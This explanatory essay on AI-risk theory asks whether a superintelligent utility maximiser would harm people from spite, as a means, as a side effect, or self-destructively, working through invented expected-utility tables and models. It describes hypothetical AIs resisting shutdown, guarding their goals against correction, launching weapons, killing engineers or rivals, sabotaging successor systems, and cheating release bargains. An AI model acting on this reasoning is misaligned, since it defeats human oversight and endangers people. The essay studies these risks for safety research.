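# Whether a superintelligent AI would act spitefully or against its own goals, and what the utility-maximiser model predicts

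## The utility-maximiser model and four kinds of harmful act

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning. Since none exists yet, predictions about how one would behave have to start from a model. The usual model, taken from economics and game theory, treats the AI as a utility maximiser, which is an agent that always takes the action it expects to serve its goals best. Such an agent harms people whenever it expects that to serve its goals best, and it never knowingly acts against its own goals. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether a superintelligence would fit this description and what it implies for cruelty, revenge and self-destruction.

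One question is whether a superintelligence would ever launch nuclear weapons when the war would also ruin its own prospects. With infrastructure like today's, the war probably would ruin them. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI which suddenly killed everyone would likely doom itself, because people run the power plants, graphics chips last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is in the heads of engineers scattered across the world. A war that destroyed cities and grids would also cut the supply of power and chips, and it might not even kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation reports his team's finding that detonating all of the world's 12,000-odd warheads would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild.

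On these facts, the AI seems to have far more to lose than to gain from a launch. Whether an agent would launch anyway depends on what it wants and believes, and simply asking whether it would do so mixes up several different reasons for doing harm.

### Side effects, means, ends and self-defeating acts

Harm can be a side effect of an act, a means to something else, or the thing the agent wanted. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for telling side effects from intended outcomes. It considers what would happen if a different action were also certain to produce a given outcome. If that action would then be just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the car would burn even if Bob did nothing, he would still want to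 light the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect. If the insurer would pay even if he did nothing, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended the payment.

Under this test, an agent can also intend intermediate steps. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists attempts to switch it off while it fetches coffee. If something else were certain to keep the robot running, the robot could stop resisting, so it intends the resistance as a means of staying on.

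The test gives different answers for a missile launch depending on the AI's motive. An AI might fire at a rival's data centre and kill the people who live nearby. Their deaths are a side effect, and the AI would have had no reason to care if the town had emptied the day before. If it fires to kill the engineers who are about to shut it down, their deaths are a means, and it would have a reason to aim somewhere else if they moved. This difference matters more for prediction than for blame. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) notes that the law counts a side effect as intended if it was extremely likely to follow from the intended act. This doctrine has been known since Jeremy Bentham as oblique intent.

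The test does not separate a means from an end, since an agent intends both. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether the agent would still cause the harm if nothing else followed from it. An agent with spite, roughly a final preference for frustrating what others want, sometimes would. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano mentions all of these possibilities in a comment on the essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. His list of ways an AI takeover could kill people includes the by-products of rapid industrialisation, threats that a weak AI makes and then carries out, and AIs that "may just not like humans very much".

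A self-defeating act is worse than an available alternative by the agent's own goals and beliefs, regardless of how it affects others. Philosophers also call such an act instrumentally irrational.

Cruelty does not make an act irrational in this sense. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and argues that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may lack some fuller kind of rationality, but he could still plan faultlessly around this preference. By the same argument, an AI that wanted people to suffer could plan their suffering faultlessly, and its acts would not be mistakes by its own standard, even if its goal were monstrous.

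An act that involves a large loss is self-defeating only if the agent had a better option. A chess player gives up the queen to force mate, and an AI that expected a shutdown might destroy half of its own hardware to prevent it.

The definition includes the agent's beliefs, so a utility maximiser can also defeat its own goals by acting on a false belief. In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the customer's address. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, which is a disaster for the delivery but the best available action given its map. Similarly, an AI that wrongly believed it could restart the chip factories after a war might launch and perish. It would have made an error of fact without acting against its goals as it saw them.

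### Goals, utility and expected utility

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to achieve a final goal. Bostrom imagines an AI whose sole final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would not value survival for its own sake, but it would usually try to survive because it couldn't calculate digits if it stopped running. It might also treat people well, but only as long as it expected this to help it calculate more digits.

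A utility function puts such goals into numbers. It assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Because actions rarely have certain results, the model compares them by expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is an action, o is one of its possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to o if it takes a, and u(o) is the utility of o. The utility-maximiser model assumes that the agent always takes the action with the highest EU. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, does not change which action the agent chooses, so a utility of zero has no special meaning.

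Beliefs enter the formula only through P and goals only through u, so agents with identical goals can act in opposite ways if their beliefs differ. The outcomes can be whole histories, as they are in Levine's version of the model, so an agent can care about how a result came about as well as the result itself. The formula doesn't require an agent to be selfish or to want to survive.

### Computing a maximum and merely fitting the description

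An agent might be a utility maximiser in the sense that it lists its options, estimates what each leads to, and picks the one with the highest score. No physical system could do this exactly in a world of any complexity. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) therefore objects that an AI obsessed with one goal would face an endless task, because it would have to list every obstacle and then every strategy against each one. The paper calls it "astronomically unlikely" that such an AI could ready itself to exterminate humanity. This argument seems too weak, since chess programs beat every human without examining every line of play. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that real systems maximise utility only approximately, but still counts them as agents.

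In the other, weaker sense, an agent may do no such calculation but still behave as if it did. Economists often mean only this, and theorems establish which patterns of preference can be described this way. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction for present AI systems, between a literal reading, in which their preferences are whatever training has reinforced, and a metaphorical one, in which talk of preferences is a useful tool for describing what the systems do.

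Without further limits, any behaviour satisfies the weaker sense. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which still maximises some utility function. Its companion page, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, explains that for any history of behaviour, some utility function ranks that history above all others. An AI that launched and perished would therefore fit too. On this reading, the claim that a superintelligence never acts against its goals is true but doesn't help predict what it will do. It yields a prediction only if someone specifies the AI's goals on other grounds and then asks what the AI will do in a new situation.

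Determining a system's goals is hard. One proposal is to measure how goal-directed a system is by how well we can predict its behaviour if we assume it is optimising a given utility function. The standard example is a mouse in a maze with cheese. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard consider the same maze without the cheese. Every path is then equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one that is searching. They conclude that such measures show how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness has no objective measure.

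That may be too strong, because experiments can rule out some explanations. Levine suggests wiring a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Each time the room cools, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. Levine cites a theorem that a system would have to track what causes what to keep hitting its target after many such rewirings. But the theorem assumes the system's utility function is known. If both the goals and the beliefs are unknown, the same behaviour fits many pairings of the two. For example, a launch could come from an AI that wanted a war and understood the consequences, or from one that wanted only to compute and was wrong about its power supply.

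### The launch as a calculation

Suppose an AI computes expected utility, at least roughly, and its only final goal is to run as many computations as possible. All the numbers here are invented. If its hardware keeps running for the long term, the AI gets 200 units of utility. If people switch it off, or its supply of power and chips fails, it gets about 0. It has three options.

| Option | Chance of running for the long term | Expected utility |
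|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone and go on depending on them | 50% | 0.50 × 200 = 100 |
| Build its own power and chip supply, then disregard people | 75% | 0.75 × 200 = 150 |
| Launch now and lose the supply it depends on | 2.5% | 0.025 × 200 = 5 |

The AI builds its own supply. This may harm people badly, for instance if its factories take their land, but the harm is a side effect and adds nothing to the 150. A launch would be self-defeating for this agent because it would give up 145 units it could have had. It loses little by waiting. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, the Existential Risk Observatory points out that an AI already in control would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

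A change in the AI's beliefs could also change its choice, even if its goal stayed the same. If it put its chance of rebuilding after a war above 75%, it would launch. People disagree about how high a real system could reasonably put that chance. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems with their own mines, factories and robots could keep growing without any human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years and suspects that restarting the world's chip factories without their staff could take decades, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems on much of the staff's unwritten knowledge, or that the systems will recover it by trial and error. An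 AI could launch before it had a finished chip industry if it had good reason to expect one before its existing chips wore out.

Other beliefs favour the opposite choice. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one hiding its intentions. If the risk of discovery cut the second option's chance of success to 40%, that option would be worth 80, and the AI would leave people alone.

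The original table is least reassuring when the AI expects people to switch it off within the hour. Suppose that both peaceful options now have a 1% chance of success, so each is worth 2 units. The launch is still worth 5, which makes it the best option. The AI would launch even though it expects a 97.5% chance that doing so will end in its own destruction, and it would not be acting against its goals.

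Changing the utility function can also change the AI's choice. If the chances are as they were originally but the AI also wants a war for its own sake, and this adds 150 units to the launch, the launch rises to 155 and becomes the best option. The AI gives up nearly all the computing it could have had, so the act is cruel and involves a large sacrifice, but it is not self-defeating. If instead the AI minds disregarding people, and this takes 60 units from the second option, that option falls to 90 and the AI stays with the arrangement worth 100.

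### Four views

Four views of a superintelligence's behaviour differ on which of these changes to expect, or on whether to trust the table at all.

One view is that a superintelligence would do harm only as a means to its goals or as a side effect of pursuing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*Resources for Chapter 5*) that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

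Threats and punishments can also be worth the losses they bring an agent, because if others expect it to carry out its threats, it may get what it wants without doing so. Bostrom noted that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a new final goal so that others would believe them.

A third view is that an AI could value harm to others as an end in itself, so the harm would add to the value of a launch.

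The last is that a superintelligence need not be a utility maximiser, a claim that the essay *There are no coherence theorems* defends. If it isn't one, its choices might not fit any table of this kind.

The first two views differ over whether a very capable agent benefits from being the sort that carries out threats even when doing so sets back its own goals, or finds less damaging ways to get the same result. The first and third differ over where an AI's final goals come from, and whether they could include ill will towards people. Christiano thinks that even a very weak preference for or against human survival could decide whether a superintelligence spares people, since doing so would take so few of its resources. The fourth view depends on whether growing capability pushes an agent's preferences towards a single utility function, and experiments with existing AI systems have some bearing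 on that question.

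## The view that a superintelligence would harm only as a means to its goals

Many of the best-known writers on AI risk expect that a superintelligence would kill people without bearing them any ill will. They argue that intelligence doesn't make an AI kind or malicious, but that almost any goal gives it reasons to keep running, protect its goals and gather resources. The AI would harm people when they got in its way, or when it had another use for their land and energy. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made much of this argument in 2008, and Bostrom stated it more carefully in 2012. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book also relies on it.

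### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. This is called the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent axes of a graph. He argues that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. The planning skill that might cure a disease would work equally well for counting the grains of sand on an island.

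Bostrom thinks people resist this idea because they picture other minds as versions of their own. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed insect-like monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists seem to have assumed that a giant insect would find women attractive. An alien from a social species might resent free-riders or care about its reputation, because evolution could have given it such motives, but an artificial mind need not have them. This matters for predictions about revenge, which in people usually starts with resentment.

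One objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent being would see that it ought to treat people well, and would therefore do so. The philosopher David Hume held that a belief about what is good cannot move anyone to act without some desire. The thesis fits Hume's view but doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, an AI could have a stronger desire that overrode them, or could plan very well without ever forming such beliefs.

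The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom says it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing. He also allows for exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He accepts that a superintelligence's behaviour could sometimes be predictable, because competent designers might know which goal they had built in, and an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives.

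Such a copy could also inherit human spite. The orthogonality thesis can't rule out a cruel superintelligence, because a wish to hurt people, like any other goal, could go with any level of intelligence. Predicting that an AI would have no such wish requires a further premise about where its goals come from. Yudkowsky and Soares's premise is that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. If its goals hardly ever refer to people, they will hardly ever include hatred of people.

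### Survival, stable goals and resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with harmless goals could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that the AI might struggle to resist. He points out that people don't have a drive to fill out their tax returns, but most do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want.

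Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Survival is the simplest case. Suppose that by some act, Bostrom's pi-calculating AI could raise its chance of continuing to run by Δp. If V is its expected utility when it keeps running and W its expected utility when it stops, the act is worth

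Δp × (V − W)

and the AI will take it if this is more than the act costs. V is usually larger than W, even though the formula has no term for a fear of death. If another system would do the same work just as well, V and W would be equal and the AI would have no reason to survive. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the related case of a weaker AI that destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goals can take over.

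An AI with many copies of itself has less to lose from the destruction of any one of them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, makes this point but adds that each copy would usually still try to preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

An AI has a reason to keep its goals unchanged because it judges any change by the goals it has now. If someone offers to make the pi-calculating AI count sand instead, it will foresee a future with fewer digits of pi and refuse. Bostrom considers preserving goals more basic than survival for software, which can switch bodies or duplicate itself. The argument covers only final goals, because an AI will drop an instrumental goal as soon as it learns of a better way to achieve its final ones. Omohundro likewise expects almost all systems to protect their utility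 functions from modification and their measures of utility from corruption.

There are exceptions. An AI might adopt a new goal so that others will trust its promises, and Bostrom also mentions one that deletes part of its utility function because that part is unlikely to matter enough to justify the storage it uses. In most cases, though, the argument implies that an AI has a reason to stay as it started, whether spiteful or not.

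Resources are useful for almost any goal because an agent with advanced technology can turn matter and energy into almost anything, including computers, backup systems and defences. Bostrom applies this even to modest goals. An AI that cared only about what happened on its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers for planning and barriers for protection. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, because each check would slightly raise its expected utility. Gathering all this matter and energy might take few resources, because a single self-copying space probe could start colonising a large part of the universe. Bostrom adds that the argument is weaker for an AI that lacks such technology or has rivals that have already claimed what is within reach.

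### Predicting power-seeking without knowing the goals

Survival and resources both give an agent power, so a more general version of the argument is that almost any agent would seek power. The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad have questioned whether anyone has shown this. Christian Tarsney tried to settle this mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) and found a true claim, but one that may be less useful for prediction than its supporters hoped.

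Tarsney imagines an expected utility maximiser whose final goals we know nothing about. He represents this ignorance by drawing its utility function at random, under rules that favour no outcome over another, exclude no range of utility functions, and give zero probability to the agent being indifferent to everything. In each situation, the agent can choose among strategies. Each strategy assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

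Suppose situation A offers every lottery that B offers and some others. The random agent is more likely to choose A, because A contains the best lottery in B and may contain a better one. It isn't certain to choose A, since it may not prefer any of the extra lotteries to its favourite in B. But if A extends the range of B in every direction, the agent will choose A with probability 1, because it can improve on its favourite lottery in B by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

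Survival fits this pattern fairly well. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get about the same result by doing nothing. Gaining information fits too, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power could predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals. His proof uses an example that can be illustrated with ten possible outcomes. In situation A, the agent can remove one outcome of its choice, and the other nine become equally likely. In situation B, it can raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 25%, and the rest have a chance of about 8% each. An agent that likes nine outcomes and dislikes one will choose A, because it can avoid the bad outcome entirely. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose B, because A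 would give that outcome a chance of only 11%. Someone who doesn't know the agent's goals can't tell which situation it would regard as giving it more power.

Nuclear war can present a choice of this kind. If a launch would only ruin the AI's supply of power and chips, it would limit what the AI can bring about, so the general argument counts against launching. But if people are about to switch the AI off, it must choose between a damaged world in which it might keep running and an intact one in which it almost certainly won't. Neither option includes everything the other offers, so the choice depends on the AI's particular goals and beliefs.

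The argument is stronger for an AI that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No expected utility maximiser could prefer another situation to absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney thinks such an agent would be tempted to seek power unless it had to give up a great deal to do so or its prospects were already very good. In a world of many evenly matched agents, we could predict much less from the argument.

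One agent can have more power without others having less. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney also doesn't claim that developers will give AI systems anything like random goals.

### Cruelty and mercy without a use

If an AI's utility function contains nothing about people, good or bad, then how it treats them matters to it only when that affects its goals. Torturing someone takes time and energy and adds nothing to the number of digits or paperclips, so an act that includes torture is slightly worse for the AI than the same act without it. The AI would be cruel only if it expected cruelty to help its goals more than the lost time and energy hurt them, perhaps by extracting information or frightening others into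 obedience.

Sparing people would use some land and energy and carry some risk, so by the same calculation the AI would do it only if living people were worth more to it than that. A record of helping people would therefore be weak evidence that it would spare them later. If Bostrom's pi-calculating AI came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, he writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

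The reasoning that rules out torture for its own sake also rules out vengeance for its own sake. Hurting someone who had harmed the AI would not undo the damage, so it would need to bring some further benefit to be worth the resources. A reputation for retaliating can be such a benefit because it makes threats credible, which complicates the prediction.

### How people might die of indifference

Soares argues that an AI indifferent to life would gain from burning the biosphere as long as this yielded more energy than it took. He recalled, from an old calculation he had not rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. The Sun holds vastly more energy, but the AI could use both. A reader replied that living matter can burn only once, whereas sunlight keeps coming. That limits the gain but gives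 an indifferent AI no reason to forgo it.

The AI might not need to touch the biosphere to destroy it. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. The resulting deaths would count as a side effect under the test that Ward and colleagues propose, because the AI would build the same collectors even if everyone had already left Earth.

Soares also gives a reason why a superintelligence might kill people deliberately, as a means of protecting its plans. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. He thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this.

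Soares doesn't expect trade to protect people, because he thinks a sufficiently capable AI would rearrange their matter into something more useful to trade with. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The horses that remain are alive largely because some people like them. In *Its Favorite Things*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the more general claim that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

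Another page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, but says the book's title does not express complete certainty. Christiano has put the chance that a takeover would kill billions closer to 50% than to 99%. Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about the AI's goals. Christiano thinks even a very weak preference for human survival could save people, whereas Soares's argument applies to an AI that is truly indifferent, and he acknowledges that the argument doesn't show an AI would be indifferent.

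### An AI that still needs people

An indifferent AI that still depended on people for power and chips would have good reason not to harm the grid or its engineers. This view therefore predicts that it would not start a nuclear war out of anger, and would usually avoid one unless it faced imminent shutdown or wrongly believed it could rebuild.

Henry Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) models how long this restraint might last. The AI in the model gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. It could buy the zinc or steal it, and would rather steal it if it could do so safely.

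The AI's behaviour depends on what people can do in response. If they can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than from the theft itself, the AI will trade. If it is too strong for them to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. A patient AI will then take only part of their output so that they stay. More surprisingly, Thompson claims that people could avoid the worst outcome even under a single AI that they can neither punish nor escape, because it would lose future zinc if it took everything now.

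To see why, let S be what the AI gains in the first period by taking everything, and s what it gains in each later period, when people have little reason or ability to produce. Let T be what it gains in every period by taking only a part, which Thompson calls taxation. The AI values a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain today, where δ is between 0 and 1. Taxing forever is at least as good as stealing when

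T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s), provided that S is larger than s. The less the AI discounts the future, the more likely it is to leave people enough to go on producing. Here are three cases with invented numbers.

| Case | S | s | T | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are productive | 100 | 10 | 40 | 0.67 |
| People are less productive | 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.89 |
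| Machines can replace people | 100 | 50 | 40 | None below 1 |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan. But an AI that feared losing its power over people would act as if it were impatient. If its discount factor (δ) were 0.9 and it expected a 50% chance of losing that power before each new period, it would value the next period's gains at 45% of today's. Even in the first case, it would take everything at once.

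Thompson adds a case in which the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough to live on, leaving the AI nothing worth stealing. If it wanted more zinc, it would have to pay in advance, which it would do if it valued the later delivery more than leaving people alone. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI is impatient.

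All of this assumes that people remain worth keeping. Thompson argues that they would, even if the AI were better than people at everything, because its computing power might be worth more on other tasks. The third case in the table is Soares's horse example with numbers. If the AI could seize the land and put machines there that produced more than it could collect in tax, then s would exceed T, and the AI would not keep the people, however patient it was. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and suggests that they might pay it to limit the damage it does, but it is unclear what they could offer it.

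Where people remain useful, the model supports the prediction about cruelty. Thompson considers an AI that enslaves people and concludes that it would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output enough, and that it would have reason to avoid torture that lowered output. This protection would end when the AI found a better source of that output.

### An AI that fears its successors

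Omohundro lists self-improvement among the first drives, since a more capable AI should be better at achieving almost any goal. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a more capable successor with different goals would threaten the AI that built it, just as a superintelligence with different goals would threaten people.

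Suppose a paperclip-making AI builds a stronger one to collect steel. The new AI might dismantle its maker's hardware for the steel. Giving the new AI the same goal may not prevent this. If each AI counts only the paperclips it makes itself, the first has built a more capable competitor. Exact copies can also end up competing for this reason.

The older AI could instead train its successor on one shared measure of paperclip production. Salib objects that training often instils a goal that only correlated with success during training. In an experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, in an environment where keys were always scarcer than chests. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal, and its more efficient successor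 might come to value casting it. The older AI would then see the successor as a failure, however many paperclips it made.

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise this danger, improve itself, and give a successor the goals it wants. Salib thinks these abilities would most likely arrive in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody knows how to guarantee an advanced system's goals. He therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could decide. If controlling a successor's goals were easier than building one, he thinks people would probably solve the problem first.

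Salib's argument challenges one item on Omohundro's list, self-improvement, but relies on another, goal preservation, because the AI avoids improving itself in order to keep its goals. Omohundro's list doesn't show which aim would prevail when the two conflict. Bostrom expects greater intelligence to be very valuable to an ambitious AI that could become the first superintelligence. An AI facing shutdown might also take the risk of creating a successor. Some improvements are less likely to change the AI's goals, including, as Salib concedes, moving the same software to faster hardware.

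The prediction also covers only AIs that choose whether to improve themselves. People may keep building stronger systems anyway, and Salib suggests that cautious AIs might try to stop them by corrupting data, adding errors to code or damaging hardware. The AIs could do this without malice, just to avoid being replaced.

### Decision theory and kindness

Soares argues that logical decision theory, which he helped to develop, gives an AI no reason to be kind. Under this family of rules, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Two such agents can cooperate where each would otherwise gain by betraying the other. Some people therefore hope that a superintelligence would spare humanity because it reasoned better about cooperation, and perhaps leave people a few stars.

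He illustrates the point with a variation on a well-known puzzle. In the original, a predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. A person who follows logical decision theory leaves the $1,000 if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, because that choice has the higher expected payoff. In Soares's version, the predictor fills both boxes whatever it expects, and the same person takes both. That person left the $1,000 in the original only because the predictor's action depended on their choice, not because they valued restraint for itself.

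People who decide whether to release an AI are in a similar position to the predictor. Suppose they ask for half the universe in exchange for letting it out. The AI has a reason to keep the bargain only if they would have refused to release an AI that was going to cheat. To do that, they would have to understand its mind well enough to tell an honest AI from one that imitates honesty. If they just guess that it has a 50% chance of keeping its word, they will release a cheat as readily as an honest AI, and the cheat will get twice as many paperclips by taking the whole universe. Soares suspects that anyone who could read an AI's mind that well could build a friendly one instead.

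Soares doubts that the AI would keep the bargain even if people asked for only one star system, which he estimates is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. Even a tiny chance that people's decision had really depended on the AI's honesty might make it worthwhile for the AI to give up so small a share. But Soares thinks that a superintelligence could study how people had made the decision and become confident enough to rule this out.

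A superintelligence might still have other reasons to spare or preserve people. Soares grants that it might store scans of human brains in case it later met aliens willing to buy them, though he gives this idea little weight. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might take seriously the possibility that it was in another superintelligence's simulation, which could give it reasons to behave in certain ways. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks that trade and some slight concern for people make survival more likely than Soares does. He roughly estimated a 40% chance that a hostile takeover would kill more than half of humanity, and about a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99%.

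Aliens or simulators would still have to offer the AI something it wanted in return for sparing people, so its mercy would be a means to its goals. Concern for people, by contrast, would have to be one of those goals already. Some of Soares's critics think training could instil that concern, especially if AIs learned to deal with other agents. Soares considers this a false hope, but his argument about decision theory doesn't address the possibility.

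## Goals and situations in which a maximiser would destroy its own future

A maximiser usually tries to survive because survival serves its goals, so it would give up its future if something else served them better. The utility-maximiser model rules out self-defeating acts but not destruction, which is the best option for some goals. In some situations, it is also the best option for an agent with ordinary goals, even one with no rival to fight and no threat to carry out.

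### Impatience

Thompson's model of theft and taxation included a discount factor, δ, for gains that come later. If g is the factor for a single year, so that a unit of utility next year is worth g units now, then one unit a year for ever, starting now, is worth

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

At g = 0.9, an endless future is worth 10 units. If the AI could get 11 units this year by running its chips so hard that they all burned out, it would do so and cease to exist. At g = 0.99, the same future is worth 100 units, so the AI would burn out its chips only if doing so got it more than 100.

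An impatient AI gives little weight to destruction in the distant future. At g = 0.9, everything from year 50 onwards is worth 10 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.05 units today. The AI would therefore accept certain destruction in 50 years in exchange for an immediate gain of about a twentieth of one year's output. At g = 0.99, it would require an immediate gain of about 60 units.

Neither bargain is self-defeating, because the AI values accepting each one more than refusing it. As in Thompson's model, danger has the same effect as impatience. Even a patient AI would choose like one with g = 0.9 if it saw a 10% chance each year of being destroyed whatever it did.

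### Goals of having less of something

An AI can achieve a goal of minimising something by ending whatever produces it. If its only final goal is to make as few errors as possible, it should switch itself off, since it will then make none. If the goal covers everyone's errors, the AI has a reason to stay on and stop people from making theirs, perhaps by killing them.

Minimising suffering raises the same problem. An AI with this goal might have to choose between holding the world's suffering at 100 units a year by good policy and killing every creature that can suffer, which would cause 5,000 units at once and none afterwards. At g = 0.9, letting the creatures live adds up to 1,000 units of suffering, so the AI spares them. At g = 0.99, it adds up to 10,000, so the AI kills them. Greater patience therefore makes this AI more dangerous, although it made the AI in the earlier example take care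 of its hardware.

A small change in how designers score an AI can have the same effect. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer could run exactly, and some close variants. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing, and shows that this counts in the agent's calculations as a reward of zero from then on. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death whenever it has something to gain by living, provided its rewards are never negative, but will choose certain death as soon as it can if they are always negative.

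For example, an AI with g = 0.9 that gets a reward of 0.7 every year values living on at 7 and dying at 0. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward it gets while alive, living on is worth −3 and death is still worth 0, so the AI prefers to die. If they also scored each year of being dead at −1, death would be worth −10 and the AI would choose to live, because adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change what the AI prefers.

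### Double or nothing

Even a patient AI that wants more of something can ruin itself by gambling. If its utility is linear in resources, meaning that each extra unit is worth as much to it as the last, it will stake everything it has on a 51% chance of doubling it, because the expected result is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times what it started with. If it wins, it will accept the same bet again for the same reason.

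| Bets accepted | Chance of having anything left | Holding if it wins every bet | Expected holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

Nearly all versions of this AI end up with nothing. The average rises because one version in several hundred thousand becomes extremely rich, and an agent with linear utility cares only about the average. If the AI can keep betting forever, there is also no best plan under the model. Stopping one bet later is always better, but never stopping leads to ruin with probability 1.

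By contrast, an AI whose utility is the logarithm of its resources would never stake everything unless it was certain to win, because every doubling adds the same amount of utility and having nothing counts as infinitely bad. If it has a 51% chance of winning an even-money bet and can choose how much to stake, it bets 2% of what it has. After ten such bets, its expected resources are only about 1.004 times what it started with, but it can't lose everything.

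If the AI's utility is bounded, no amount of resources can raise it above a certain ceiling. An example is w/(1 + w), where w is the AI's resources and the ceiling is 1. If the AI has 1 unit, keeping it gives a utility of 0.5 and the bet gives an expected utility of 0.51 × 0.67 = 0.34, so the AI refuses. But if it has only 0.01 units, the bet gives 0.0100 and keeping them gives 0.0099, so it accepts. An agent with bounded utility that is far below its ceiling takes much the same risks as one with linear utility.

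### Enormous prizes at tiny odds

Philosophers call a way of choosing fanatical if it would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. An expected utility maximiser with unbounded utility is fanatical when such prizes are available. For example, an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of computations might be sure of 10⁵⁰ and see a 10⁻³⁰ chance that a speculative experiment would allow 10⁹⁰. The experiment has an expected value of 10⁶⁰ computations, so the agent will run it even if failure is almost certain and would destroy the agent.

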